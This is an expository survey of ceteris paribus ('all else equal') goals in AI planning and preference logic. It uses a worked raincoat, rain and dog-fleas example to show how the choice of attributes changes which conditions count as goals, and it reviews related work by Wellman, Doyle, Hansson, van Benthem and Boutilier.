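The totals don't measure how desirable a condition is. Raising the value of the best outcome from 4.5 to 10 leaves the agent's order unchanged, and the coat-off outcomes then total 14.5 against 9. "Coat off" is still not a goal in any exact framing, because the test depends only on the order. A higher total under one suitable set of numbers therefore doesn't establish a strict goal, though an equal total is enough to rule one out.

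γ is a goal in at least one exact framing if and only if there are equally many outcomes with and without γ and, when each group is ranked from best to worst, the outcome with γ is at least as good at every place. If this condition holds, pairing the outcomes at each place gives such a framing. Conversely, if γ is a goal in some exact framing, then the k best outcomes without γ have k different partners, each at least as good as the k-th best outcome without γ. The k-th best outcome with γ must therefore be at least as good as the k-th best without it.

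Staying out of the rain passes, with 4.5, 3.5, 3 and 2 against 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0. A dog without fleas also passes, with 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5 against 3, 2, 1 and 0. The coat fails in both directions, because having it off is better in the first two places and worse in the last two.

A goal that passes under one framing can fail under another. As with the coat, there are 24 possible pairings, and an exact framing exists for each. Staying out of the rain is a goal in 18 of them. It fails in the other six, which pair the outcome worth 2 with the one worth 2.5. Having a dog without fleas is a goal in only eight, although the agent always prefers her dog free of fleas when coat and rain stay the same.

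The limit disappears when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose an agent cares only about having a higher bank balance, which can be any whole number of pounds, positive or negative. One framing describes each balance by whether it is even and by half its amount, rounded up. Balances of 10 and 9 then form a matched pair, as do 12 and 11. The even balance in each pair is one pound higher, so an even balance is a strict goal. If half the amount is rounded down instead, 10 matches 11 and 12 matches 13, so an odd balance is a strict goal. Both framings are exact, since each combination of "even or odd" with a whole number describes exactly one balance. The proof by totals fails here because infinitely many balances have no total.

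The worker's choice between weekly jobs doesn't contradict the limit for finite sets. Higher pay can be better at equal hours and worse at an equal hourly rate, but no finite set of jobs makes both descriptions exact, and the reversal depends on jobs left without a match. Suppose the jobs pay 1,000 or 1,200 a week, with the same choices of hours at either level. The job with the shortest hours at 1,200 then has a higher hourly rate than any job at 1,000, so no job at 1,000 matches it when the rate is held equal.

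### Ruling out outcomes

An agent's verdict can also change while the attributes stay the same, as it did when Doyle and colleagues supposed that the agent was already out in the rain. Doyle and Wellman generalize this, arguing that an agent shouldn't have to compare outcomes that its knowledge, or the way it is made, rules out. Leaving out these outcomes affects which comparisons the test includes, as does adding invented outcomes to fill gaps.

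Their definition uses a set R of outcomes still under consideration. Outcomes are matched by the same rule as before, but a pair counts only if both of its outcomes are in R. By Theorem 8 of the 1994 paper, if γ is not a goal, then ¬γ is a strict goal for some R. If neither γ nor ¬γ is a goal, one choice of R makes γ a strict goal and another makes ¬γ one.

The paper omits the one-line proof. If γ is not a goal, some matched pair favours ¬γ, and R can consist of the two outcomes in that pair. In the raincoat example, having the coat on is a strict goal when R contains only the outcomes worth 2.5 and 1.5, and having it off is a strict goal when R contains only those worth 4.5 and 3.5.

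So far this resembles Proposition 2, but ruling out outcomes is less powerful than choosing new attributes, because it can only remove matched pairs and a new list can also create them. With coat, rain and fleas as the attributes, no choice of R makes being out in the rain a strict goal, because the outcome with rain is not the better one in any of the four pairs. A new list can make it a strict goal by matching the outcome worth 2.5 with the one worth 2, which the old list did not match because they differ in fleas as well as rain.

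Doyle and Wellman also prove that a condition is a goal among all outcomes exactly when it is a goal for every R. This is close to the 1991 paper's claim about exact framings, and it is correct because the rule for matching outcomes doesn't change. An agent that keeps to one such rule loses no goals when it learns that some outcomes are impossible, however many it rules out.

The agent may still lose a *strict* goal, because removing outcomes may break up every pair in which the goal made a difference. If the agent knows it is locked indoors, all the outcomes in the rain drop out, and the remaining outcomes have no partners to be compared with. Staying out of the rain is then still a goal, but trivially, so is being out in it.

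## What goes wrong when a planner pursues such goals

A designer who gives a planning program a list of goals needs to know which choices between plans those goals justify. So far the goals have come from the agent's preference order. Wellman and Doyle also ask the reverse question of how much of that order someone could recover from the goals alone.

### Ranking plans by their goals

Take a framing in which each goal has its own attribute, and let the residual now be everything on the list apart from the goals. An outcome ω is *goal-preferred* to an outcome ω′ if

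1. ω and ω′ have the same residual, and
2. ω satisfies every goal that ω′ satisfies.

If the agent knows what each plan will lead to, one plan is goal-preferred to another when its outcome is. (For plans with uncertain results, Wellman and Doyle refer to stochastic dominance, a way of ranking probability distributions, but don't develop it.)

Suppose the attributes are coat, rain and fleas, and the goals are staying out of the rain and having a dog without fleas. The coat is then the residual. Among the four outcomes with the coat off, the goals rank being indoors with a flea-free dog (4.5) first and being in the rain with a flea-ridden dog (0) last. They don't rank the other two against each other, because each achieves only one goal. The same holds with the coat on, and the goals never rank an outcome with the coat on against one with it off. The goals therefore rank ten of the 28 pairs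 that the eight outcomes form.

Proposition 3 of the 1991 paper states that, if the framing is exact, ω is goal-preferred to ω′ exactly when ω is at least as good as ω′ in every preference order that makes all these propositions goals, so nothing more follows from the goals. The paper gives no proof, but there is a short one. If ω is goal-preferred to ω′, start from ω′ and add the missing goals one at a time. Each step moves within a matched pair to an outcome that is at least as good, and the last step reaches ω. If ω is not goal-preferred to ω′, consider an agent who assigns the value 1 to ω′ and to every outcome goal-preferred to it, and 0 to all the rest. Achieving another goal never takes an outcome out of the group worth 1, so all the propositions are goals for this agent too, but she ranks ω′ above ω.

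If the framing has gaps, a step may lead to a combination that no outcome has. For example, when "has bananas" and "has eaten" described the monkey's only two outcomes, lacking bananas and not having eaten were both trivially goals. The definition then makes the hungry outcome goal-preferred to the fed one, although the monkey prefers to eat. With gaps, goal preference can therefore contradict the agent's own preference order, although Wellman and Doyle describe it as part of that order without limiting this to exact framings.

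Even in an exact framing, the ranking decides few comparisons. If walking distance is one of the attributes, the monkey's plans for using near and distant boxes have different residuals, so the goal of being fed doesn't rank them. Wellman and Doyle conclude that a planner's goals alone can't usually justify its behaviour.

### A coat indoors

Planners use goals in ways this ranking doesn't justify. A typical planner takes a list of conditions and tries to make all of them true, regardless of what else changes. This can go wrong if the conditions are goals only when outcomes are described in a particular way.

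Suppose the agent is indoors with her coat off and her dog has fleas. This outcome has a value of 3. She can put on the coat, treat the dog, do both or do neither. She stays indoors whichever she chooses.

| Plan | Coat | Dog free of fleas | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | off | no | 3 |
| Put on the coat | on | no | 2 |
| Treat the dog | off | yes | 4.5 |
| Do both | on | yes | 3.5 |

The designer describes outcomes by "coat on", "no fleas", "coat on indoors" and "coat off indoors". Under this description, "coat on" and "no fleas" are both strict goals, so the designer gives them to the planner. The planner achieves both and scores 3.5, but only treating the dog for fleas would have scored 4.5.

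This framing has no comparison between these two results, because they also differ in "coat on indoors" and "coat off indoors", so neither plan is goal-preferred to the other. "Coat on" became a goal only because of the two matched pairs in the rain, and no comparison in this framing supports putting a coat on indoors.

A designer who ranked plans strictly by goal preference would therefore avoid the mistake. Treating the dog ranks above doing nothing, because the residual is the same and the dog loses its fleas, and the goals give no reason to add the coat. The mistake comes from keeping the goals and dropping the framing, which is easy to do because the usual input to a planner doesn't include what the designer held equal when choosing the goals. Russell and Holden (2010), in *Handling Goal Utility Dependencies in a Satisfiability Framework*, give the standard definition of a planning problem,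 which consists of the predicates that describe states, the facts that are true at the start, the facts that must be true at the end and the available actions.

Testing might not reveal the problem either. The planner achieves both its goals, and the agent ends up better off than she started, because treating the dog gains 1.5 and putting on the coat loses only 1.

The list that makes "coat off" a strict goal leads to the opposite mistake. If the agent is out in the rain with her coat on and her dog has fleas, her situation has a value of 1. A planner with the goals "coat off" and "no fleas" takes off her coat and treats the dog, which raises the value to 1.5. Treating the dog and leaving her coat on would raise it to 2.5.

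### Splitting and combining goals

In AND/OR search, planners also make new goals by replacing a compound goal with simpler subgoals. To achieve "γ and γ′", a planner has to achieve both parts, and to achieve "γ or γ′", it can choose either. Wellman and Doyle asked whether the resulting conditions are still goals.

Let φ be a framing with attributes for γ and γ′, and let β stand for the rest of the list. Proposition 4 says that if γ is a goal in φ, then

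1. "γ and γ′" is a goal in the framing with the attributes "γ and γ′", "neither γ nor γ′", γ′ and β;
2. "γ or γ′" is a goal in the framing with the attributes "γ or γ′", "not both γ and γ′", γ′ and β.

The new lists are chosen to leave few pairs of outcomes to compare. In the framing for "γ and γ′", the residual includes γ′, so an outcome with both conditions can only match an outcome that has γ′ without γ. The matched pairs are therefore the old matched pairs for γ in which γ′ holds. In the framing for "γ or γ′", they are the old pairs in which γ′ fails. Since the outcome with γ was at least as good as the one without it in every old pair, the same is true in both framings.

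The proposition does not require γ′ to be desirable. Staying out of the rain is a goal when the attributes are coat, rain and fleas, so "out of the rain with a flea-ridden dog" is a goal in the corresponding framing. In that framing, it only has to be preferred to being in the rain with a flea-ridden dog.

The converses fail, and this matters more to a planner that splits goals. With the attributes that Proposition 4 prescribes, "coat on and in the rain" is a strict goal, because the matched pairs are 2.5 against 1.5 and 1 against 0. But with coat, rain and fleas as the attributes, "coat on" is not a goal, and "in the rain" is worse in every pair. A planner that splits the conjunction would still treat going out in the rain as a subgoal. If the agent started with the best outcome, indoors without a coat and with a healthy dog (4.5), achieving both subgoals would bring her down to 2.5.

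A designer who knew that both the conjunction and the disjunction were goals in their respective framings could infer that γ is a goal in φ, because the two sets of pairs together make up all the pairs for γ. Knowing only one of these facts would leave half the cases undecided.

The conjunction about the coat was a goal only because its framing left out so many comparisons. Doyle and colleagues give a case in which the conjunction really is the best result and splitting it is still unsound. They rank four outcomes from best to worst: p and q, neither, p alone, q alone. Someone thinking of moving house might have this ranking, where p is buying the new house and q is selling the old one. Doing both is best. Doing neither leaves her where she is, buying without selling leaves her with two mortgages, and selling without buying leaves her with nowhere to live.

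"Buy and sell" is desirable here because it beats all three alternatives. Buying is not desirable by itself, since it is better than not buying if she sells and worse if she doesn't. The same is true of selling. A planner that adopts the two as separate subgoals does no harm if it completes both. But if the sale falls through after the purchase, she is worse off than if the planner had never started, even though it has achieved one subgoal instead of none. Doyle and colleagues warn that a planner using such operations either risks acting against the agent's preferences or adds assumptions that effectively change them.

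Doyle and Wellman used the same order again in 1994 and said that "p or q" is also a goal. If all four outcomes are comparable, as their set-up suggests, this claim can't be right, because doing neither ranks above doing only one.

Combining goals is safer than splitting them. Doyle and colleagues proved that if two simple conditions concern separate attributes and each is desirable, then satisfying both is desirable, and so is satisfying at least one. Their rule for judging the combined condition lets both attributes vary and holds the others constant. The result can fail if the planner judges the combined condition in another framing, even when the original framing was exact.

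For an example, replace "coat on" with "the coat suits the weather" (on in the rain, off indoors) and keep rain and fleas. This framing is exact, and "the coat suits the weather" and "no fleas" are both strict goals in it. Now describe the same outcomes by four attributes:

- the coat suits the weather and the dog has no fleas;
- the coat is on;
- the dog has no fleas;
- the agent is in the rain and the dog has fleas.

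The conjunction has two matched pairs, both with a flea-free dog. With the coat off, the conjunction is satisfied indoors, and that outcome is worth 4.5, against 1.5 in the rain. With the coat on, it is satisfied in the rain, and that outcome is worth 2.5, against 3.5 indoors. The conjunction is therefore not a goal. If the coat has to stay on, the only way to make it suit the weather is to go out in the rain, which lowers the value more than the mismatch did.

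### Achieving a goal at a loss

A planner can also lose value while pursuing a goal that is sound in its own framing. Wellman and Doyle note that achieving a goal need not raise expected utility, because the goal may have bad consequences through "its probabilistic and logical relation to other attributes". For example, achieving "coat on and in the rain" logically requires being in the rain.

To see the probabilistic relation, suppose that the eight values also measure how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another, so that averaging them makes sense. She is at home without a coat, her dog has fleas, and she can get it treated only by walking to the vet. There is a 60% chance of rain on the walk. Walking with her coat on is worth 2.5 if it rains and 3.5 if it doesn't, for an average of 2.9. Walking without it is worth 1.5 if it rains and 4.5 if it doesn't, for an average of 2.7. Staying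 at home is worth 3.

Having a dog without fleas is a strict goal in the exact framing of coat, rain and fleas, and either walk is certain to achieve it, but she should still stay at home. If the chance of rain were 40%, both walks would be worth taking, at 3.1 with the coat and 3.3 without it. The goal and the preference order are the same in both cases. The difference is the chance that getting the treatment also means getting soaked, which the test for a goal leaves out because it holds rain equal.

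### Why planners keep goals

Wellman and Doyle still see a use for goals as a heuristic that approximates the agent's preferences and reduces computation. A planner that maximizes utility has to establish that no other plan is better before it can stop, whereas a planner with a goal only has to check whether its current plan achieves it. Adopting a goal also fixes some attributes of the outcome, which leaves fewer to consider and gives the search structure.

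Settling each decision by its own goal can save a planner many comparisons. The agent with a coat and a dog had two decisions to make and so four plans to compare. Twenty independent yes-or-no decisions would give more than a million plans, but a planner that settles each decision separately makes only twenty choices. Splitting goals can help for the same reason. Doyle and Wellman remark that the tallest smartest Patagonians may be neither the tallest Patagonians nor the smartest, but that someone looking for them "could do worse" than start with those two groups.

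This is a good defence of using goals to find candidate plans, but a weaker defence of choosing between plans by counting the goals they achieve. In the coat example, the planner could have used its goals to find the two actions and then compared the four results, which would have taken almost no effort and gained 1.

### Weights on goals

Many later planners do compare results. In *oversubscription* or *partial satisfaction* planning, the planner may leave some goals, called *soft goals*, unachieved. Each soft goal has a weight. In Keyder and Geffner's *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, the best plan has the highest total weight of achieved goals minus the cost of its actions. The paper shows that an ordinary cost-minimizing planner can solve such problems too. Each soft goal becomes a requirement that the planner can meet at the end of the plan, at zero cost if the goal holds or at a cost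 equal to the goal's weight if it doesn't.

Weights settle the trade-offs that a bare list of goals leaves open, but they assume that a soft goal adds the same amount to utility whatever else is true. Wellman and Doyle had already objected in 1991 that this goes far beyond what people ordinarily mean by having a goal. The agent in the raincoat example can give "no fleas" a weight of 1.5, but no weight is right for "coat on", which adds 1 in the rain and subtracts 1 indoors. With any positive weight, the planner will put on the coat indoors unless the action's cost is greater than the weight.

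*Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) looks for a middle ground that keeps goals but also accounts for partial satisfaction and the resources a plan uses. Other papers drop the assumption that each goal has a separate value. *An Optimization Framework for Interdependent Planning Goals*, by Estlin and Gaines, describes work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on problems where achieving one goal can raise or lower the utility of another. *Planning with Goal Utility Dependencies*, by Do, Benton and colleagues, represents such effects with generalized additive independence, an existing model of utility that Russell and Holden also use and credit to Bacchus and Grove (1995). For example, an image and a rock sample from the same site may be worth more to a planetary rover together than the sum of their separate values, while a second set of chairs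 gets in the way for someone furnishing a room.

The model divides the goals into groups G₁, …, Gₖ, which may overlap, and gives each group a table of values. If a plan achieves the set of goals S, its utility before costs is

u(S) = f₁(S ∩ G₁) + … + fₖ(S ∩ Gₖ).

The values in the raincoat example have this form. One table assigns 3 to being indoors without a coat, 2 to being indoors with one, 1 to being in the rain with one and 0 to being in the rain without one. Another adds 1.5 if the dog has no fleas. A planner with these tables would treat the dog and leave the coat off.

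In such a planner, "coat on" is a variable whose contribution depends on other variables, rather than a goal in Wellman and Doyle's sense, and the planner does not need to determine whether it is desirable by itself. Changing the description leaves the choice of plan unchanged, provided that the designer rewrites the tables so that every outcome keeps its value. The description still affects how many numbers the designer has to supply. In the worst case, u needs a separate entry for every combination of goals, so ten goals require 1,024 entries. But if "the coat suits the weather" replaces "coat on", the raincoat example needs no combined table, because separate weights of 1, 2 and 1.5 reproduce all eight values.

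Russell and Holden compared two computer methods for solving these problems. One solved two to three times as many subproblems as the other in some domains and fell behind by a smaller margin in others. The researchers took their goals from existing planning competitions and generated the utilities at random, so the experiment measured the programs' speed and did not test whether the goals were the right ones to assign utilities to.

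### Preferences that carry their own "all else"

*Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2022) uses preferences at an earlier stage, to make a vague goal specific. A BDI agent is a program built around beliefs, desires and intentions. Its goal might be to order a meal, with the soup, main course and wine left open. The programmer supplies conditional preferences, such as fish over meat in a French restaurant, vegetable soup if the main course is fish, and red wine with vegetable soup. In the paper's example, the agent is in a French restaurant and can choose among eight meals. It orders vegetable soup, fish and red wine, because that is the only meal with no other ranked above it.

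The notation extends conditional preference networks, which represent "all else equal" preferences that depend on other attributes. In each statement, the programmer marks which parameters must be the same on both sides of the comparison and which may differ. The preference for fish applies only when the soup and wine are the same, while a preference for staying at the present restaurant applies whatever the meal. Each preference therefore includes the information that was lost in the coat example.

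The method also allows preferences that a standard network would rule out as circular. For example, the choice of main course can depend on the restaurant, and the choice of restaurant on the main course. This is possible because the agent makes the two decisions at different times, in what Mohajeriparizi and colleagues call "two different frames of choice".

But what can be held equal depends on how the programmer has written the goal. When the agent refines a goal, Mohajeriparizi and colleagues treat only that goal's parameters as relevant. In their program, a meal consists of a soup, a main course and a wine. If the programmer added the price, someone would have to decide whether each existing preference still held when the prices differed. The paper has no rule for choosing a goal's parameters.

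### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent planning research still starts from a list of facts or goals that someone else wrote. *SimGuide* (2026) has an agent plan for a user whose preferences vary with context. It scores a plan by adding up the weights of the preferences the plan satisfies and subtracting penalties for breaking soft constraints, with higher-priority contexts given more influence. It rules out any plan that breaks a hard constraint. Within a context, a preference's weight doesn't depend on what else the plan achieves, so "coat on" would again count in favour of wearing a coat indoors unless the designer wrote the weather into the preference. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (2026) studies which actions to drop from a plan to keep it within a budget, and it also attaches utilities to single facts.

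Other work looks for conflicts between goals. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) explains to users why a planner can't satisfy all their goals. It finds the smallest sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, and the smallest sets whose removal would make the rest achievable. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) proposes queries over all the plans for a problem, which can show the largest set of soft goals a plan could achieve. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (2025) works backwards from goals, one at a time or in groups, to rules for achieving them. It notes that two goals may conflict when a planner pursues them together.

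In all three, a conflict means that achieving one goal interferes with achieving another. "Coat on" and "no fleas" don't conflict in that sense, since the agent can easily have both. Searching for conflicts therefore wouldn't reveal any problem with the plan that leaves her worse off by 1.

*Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) comes closest to addressing the choice of variables. It criticizes oversubscription planners because someone has to specify all the permitted goal conditions in advance, and it considers changing the goals. An agent that can't deliver two packages as instructed might deliver only one, or unload both at a different location. These new goals still use the packages and locations of the original problem. In the raincoat example, the same approach might lead a planner to consider dropping "coat on". To determine whether this was an improvement, the planner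 would need to compare 4.5 with 3.5, but its goals don't contain those values.

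## Other definitions of desirability and what each depends on

Whether a raincoat is a goal in Wellman and Doyle's sense depends on a list of attributes. Logicians, philosophers and other computer scientists have defined desirability without such a list. Each of their definitions uses something else to determine which outcomes to compare with each other, and that choice affects what is desirable for the agent with the coat and the dog.

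### What a sentence mentions

Von Wright's logic covers preferences between any two conditions, such as having a raincoat and having an umbrella. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explained these preferences in terms of changes. Someone who prefers the raincoat would rather lose the umbrella than the raincoat if she had both, and would rather gain the raincoat than the umbrella if she had neither. In both cases, she is comparing having only the raincoat with having only the umbrella.

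His principle that a preference must hold both with and without any unmentioned condition goes by the name of amplification. Write A > B for "A is preferred to B", and let C be an atomic sentence (one not built from simpler sentences with "and", "or" or "not") that appears in neither A nor B. Then A > B is equivalent to the following two preferences together:

(A and C) > (B and C)

(A and not C) > (B and not C)

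If this is applied to every unmentioned atomic sentence, the only outcomes compared are those that agree on all of them. If the atomic sentences are "the coat is on", "she is out in the rain" and "the dog has no fleas", the comparisons for the coat are the same four as before, so she prefers neither having it on nor having it off.

The atomic sentences serve as the attributes, so amplification doesn't always hold under substitution, the usual rule of logic that lets one replace an atomic sentence with any other sentence throughout a valid principle. The agent prefers being out of the rain to being in it, whether or not her dog has fleas. If we replace "the dog has no fleas" with "she is out in the rain if and only if the dog has no fleas", amplification would require her to prefer being out of the rain with a flea-ridden dog to being in the rain with a healthy one. But with her coat on, she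 prefers the second outcome, which is worth 2.5, to the first, which is worth 2.

A rule based on what a sentence mentions can also go wrong when the atomic sentences stay the same. Van Benthem and colleagues reconstruct von Wright's definition so that a preference compares only outcomes that agree on every atomic sentence it doesn't mention. Under this rule, the agent prefers being out of the rain to being in it. But if "out of the rain" is replaced with "out of the rain with a healthy dog, or out of the rain with a flea-ridden dog", the meaning is the same, yet the sentence now mentions fleas, so the outcomes compared may differ in whether the dog has them. The comparison of 2 with 2.5 is then included again, and the agent no longer counts as preferring to be out of the rain.

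The logic of relative desire that Doyle and colleagues proposed in 1991 avoids this problem by using a sentence's *support*, the smallest set of atomic sentences that determines whether the sentence is true. The longer sentence about the rain has the same support as the shorter one, since the dog makes no difference to whether the longer one is true. A sentence is a desire if every way of making it true is at least as good as every way of making it false, with all atomic sentences outside its support held equal. So if two sentences are logically equivalent, either both are desires or neither is.

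But they get the same verdict only if the atomic sentences stay the same. Suppose a designer keeps "the coat is on" and "she is out in the rain" as atomic sentences, but replaces the one about fleas with "she is out in the rain if and only if the dog has no fleas". "The dog has no fleas" is now a compound, true when the two sentences about rain are both true or both false. Its support contains both of them, which leaves only the coat to hold equal. With the coat off, the test now compares being out in the rain when the dog has no fleas (1.5) to being indoors when it has fleas (3), so "the dog has no fleas" is no longer a desire.

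The more atomic sentences a condition depends on, the less we hold equal when we judge it. A condition that depends on all of them has to pass the test of dominance. The choice of atomic sentences in this logic can therefore affect our judgment by changing both what we hold equal and how much we hold equal.

### Supplying the comparisons directly

The classes of like outcomes that Doyle and Wellman used in 1994 don't have to come from sentences or attributes. They come from a *contextual equivalence*, a function that takes the propositions under comparison and returns a division of the outcomes into classes. A is at least as good as B if

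ω ≿ ω′ whenever ω satisfies A but not B, ω′ satisfies B but not A, and ω and ω′ are in the same class.

For a goal, B is simply the opposite of A.

The function may return a different division for each comparison. For the coat, it might group outcomes that have the same weather and the same state of the dog, and then neither "coat on" nor "coat off" is a goal. If it instead does this only for outcomes in the rain and puts each indoor outcome in its own class, "coat on" is a strict goal, without an added attribute like "coat on indoors". If it groups outcomes by weather alone, wearing the coat in the rain with a flea-ridden dog (1) would have to be at least as good as going without it in the rain with a healthy dog (1.5), so "coat on" would fail even the comparisons in the rain.

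Every condition is trivially a goal if each outcome has its own class, while the definition becomes dominance if all outcomes share a single class. Between these extremes, which conditions are goals depends on the function.

Doyle and Wellman describe some conditions that a reasonable function might meet. Under one of them, *additivity*, the classes for judging two propositions together should come from joining the classes for judging each. Suppose that judging the coat links outcomes that differ only in the coat, and that judging fleas links outcomes that differ only in fleas. Judging both should then link any two outcomes with the same weather, since one can get from either to the other by changing the coat and then the fleas. Functions that also meet two further conditions behave like lists of attributes, and Doyle and Wellman derive rules for combining goals from them. But the conditions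 concern only the structure of the classes. The list with fleas and the list with "in the rain if and only if the dog has no fleas" have the same structure, so the conditions are no reason to prefer the first.

Their definition makes two conditions equally good whenever one guarantees the other. Every raincoat is a coat, so nobody can wear a raincoat without wearing a coat. That leaves no pairs of outcomes for comparing "wearing a raincoat" with "wearing a coat", and the two count as equally good however much the person likes raincoats. As a result, preferences aren't always transitive. By this definition, being out in the rain is as good as any condition that always holds, and such a condition is as good as being out of the rain, but the person doesn't think being in the rain is as good as being out of it.

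Hansson's definition in *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) normally compares A with B by comparing "A without B" with "B without A". But if A guarantees B, "A without B" is impossible, so the definition uses A instead. For example, it compares wearing a raincoat with wearing a coat by comparing the raincoat with some other coat, which is probably what anyone making that comparison has in mind.

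Hansson also drops the assumption that the things compared are complete outcomes. His alternatives are *contextually complete*, meaning that they all answer the same questions but needn't answer every question. If nobody has mentioned the dog, there are four alternatives, one for each combination of coat and weather. A *representation function* then selects the pairs of alternatives that are relevant to a comparison. One condition is at least as good as another if, in every selected pair, the alternative that represents it is at least as good as the other alternative. If the function selects pairs with the same weather, wearing the coat can't be ranked above or below going without it, but if the function selects only the pair in the rain, the coat is desirable.

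Leaving out the dog simplifies the comparison, but each alternative now covers two of the original outcomes. "In the rain with her coat on" covers outcomes worth 2.5 and 1, and "in the rain without it" covers outcomes worth 1.5 and 0. Ranking the eight outcomes doesn't by itself rank these alternatives, just as it doesn't rank other sets of outcomes. Hansson therefore starts from preferences over the alternatives. Someone has to choose both the alternatives and the function before the definition can be applied.

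Van Benthem and colleagues include what to hold equal in the preference statement itself, as a set of sentences Γ (gamma). Two outcomes match if every sentence in Γ has the same truth value in both. An agent strictly prefers A to B with Γ held equal if every outcome with A is better than every matching outcome with B.

If Γ contains the sentences about rain and fleas, the agent has no preference between having the coat on and having it off. If Γ also contains "the coat is on indoors" and "the coat is off indoors", she prefers having it on. In this logic the two results describe different preferences, and both are true of her. A claim that the coat is desirable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies Γ.

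When Γ is finite, one can translate such a statement into a logic without Γ by writing a separate preference for each combination of truth values, which makes four preferences for rain and fleas. Including Γ in the notation lets one reason about what is held equal. For example, van Benthem and colleagues treat adding a sentence to Γ as an action, like putting an item on an agenda.

They also use their logic to test von Wright's principles. Amplification holds, but his principle that nobody can prefer A to B and also B to A fails when no outcome satisfies A, because both preferences then hold trivially. Missing pairs had the same effect in the framings with gaps.

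The logic doesn't determine what Γ should contain, but some fields have a convention for it. In game theory, a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player would do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Everyone who uses the concept agrees that "all else" means what the other players do, but there is no such convention for the coat example.

### The nearest alternative

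Another approach compares the agent's actual situation with the most similar situation in which the condition is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a logic of this kind by Daniel Osherson and Scott Weinstein (2012), which uses a *selection function* to pick the closest possible world where a given sentence is true. To judge whether a fire alarm is desirable in a house that has none, one compares the actual world with the closest world in which the house has an alarm.

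Suppose the agent is out in the rain with her coat on and her dog is healthy, an outcome worth 2.5. The closest world without the coat is presumably the same walk without it, worth 1.5, so the coat is desirable. If she is indoors without a coat, an outcome worth 4.5, the closest world with one is worth 3.5, so the coat isn't desirable. Whether the coat is desirable depends on where she is, as it does when people talk about wanting a coat.

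Osherson and Weinstein also give each kind of reason its own scale of value. An alarm may be better than no alarm on the safety scale but worse on the cost scale.

The verdict in the rainy case depends on the closest world without a coat also being rainy. This is plausible because taking off a coat doesn't stop the rain, but that fact about the weather can't be inferred from the agent's preferences. If closeness is measured by how many features two worlds share, it depends on which features are listed.

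Doyle and colleagues mention a variant of their own logic that has this dependence. It changes an outcome by changing the truth values of as small a set of atomic sentences as possible. With coat, rain and fleas as the atomic sentences, taking off the coat in the rain changes one of them. If "the coat suits the weather", which is true when the coat is on in the rain or off indoors, replaces the sentence about rain, taking off the coat in the rain changes two, because the new sentence also becomes false. Being indoors without the coat differs from wearing it in the rain only in whether the coat is on. The smallest change therefore takes her indoors, to an outcome worth 4.5, and the coat is undesirable even in the rain.

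Hansson suggested that a similarity relation could also determine which pairs his representation function selects. That would give the function a basis, but the similarity relation would need a basis too.

### All else normal

People sometimes use "other things being equal" to mean "in normal circumstances". Van Benthem and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers red wine to white except with fish. If the food is held equal, she has no general preference, because she prefers red with meat and white with fish. If a meal with fish counts as an exception, she does prefer red. When someone can list all the normal conditions, this reading is less demanding than "all else equal", because the preference has to hold only where all those conditions are met, not for every combination of met and unmet conditions.

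Boutilier objects in *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals* that very few conditions are goals in Wellman and Doyle's sense, because their definition requires the agent to be better off with a goal whatever else is true. Even "Thou shalt not kill" has exceptions, such as self-defence. One could build the exceptions into the goal, but the result would be long and unnatural.

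In Boutilier's own logic, "ideally B, given A" means that B is true in all the most preferred outcomes where A is true. The agent's best outcome has the coat off, so ideally the coat is off. The best outcome in the rain has the coat on, so ideally the coat is on, given rain. The two statements are consistent because a general preference can have exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier, 1994) gives the example of someone who prefers coffee, but prefers tea if the coffee urn is empty and a fresh supply will take time, unless it is late at night, in which case they prefer coffee after all.

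This definition doesn't require a list of attributes. The most preferred outcomes where A is true are the same however one describes them, so a new description never changes whether A is desirable.

It achieves this by ignoring every outcome except the best ones. Anything true in the best outcomes is ideal, including "the coat is off or she is out in the rain", although going out in the rain would make things worse. Boutilier discusses a well-known version of this puzzle, in which "ideally, you help someone" implies "ideally, you help him or kill him". He replies that such a statement describes the best outcomes and doesn't recommend every way of making it true.

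Because the top outcomes can change when a new fact is added, the logic also needs an extra assumption to handle irrelevant information. In Boutilier's example, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother and ought to phone to say she is coming, but if she doesn't buy the ticket, she ought not to phone. Given only that she doesn't buy it, it follows that she ought not to phone. If we add that it will rain, this no longer follows, because the stated preferences leave open whether rain makes a difference. Boutilier therefore assumes, using a method by Judea Pearl, that every outcome is as good as the stated preferences allow. Holding all else equal would have handled the rain without this assumption, provided that rain was on the list.

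A statement of the form "ideally B, given A" can guide an agent only if the agent knows which A to use. In Boutilier's main example, the agent sees clouds and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Clouds normally bring rain, but the best outcome with clouds is a dry day without an umbrella, so taking clouds as A seems to favor leaving the umbrella at home. Boutilier therefore adds a second ordering, which ranks outcomes by how normal they are. The agent first works out what to expect and then looks for the best outcome in which those expectations are true. Here it expects rain, so it takes the umbrella. Likewise, the agent in the raincoat example would want her coat if rain was normal and not otherwise, with the same preferences in both cases.

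If neither rain nor dry weather is more normal than the other, Boutilier considers two strategies. An adventurous agent aims for the best result that is still possible and leaves the coat off, which could bring 4.5. A cautious agent avoids the worst result and puts the coat on, because she gets at least 1 with it but might get 0 without it. The two agents have the same preferences and beliefs but adopt opposite goals.

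Boutilier also has to separate what the agent can change from what it can't. He imagines a robot that looks after an office thermostat. The thermostat is set high, but the owner almost certainly wants it set low. If the robot considers the best outcomes in which everything it knows is true, the thermostat is set high in all of them, because the robot knows that it is set high. The robot should therefore take as given only the facts it can't affect.

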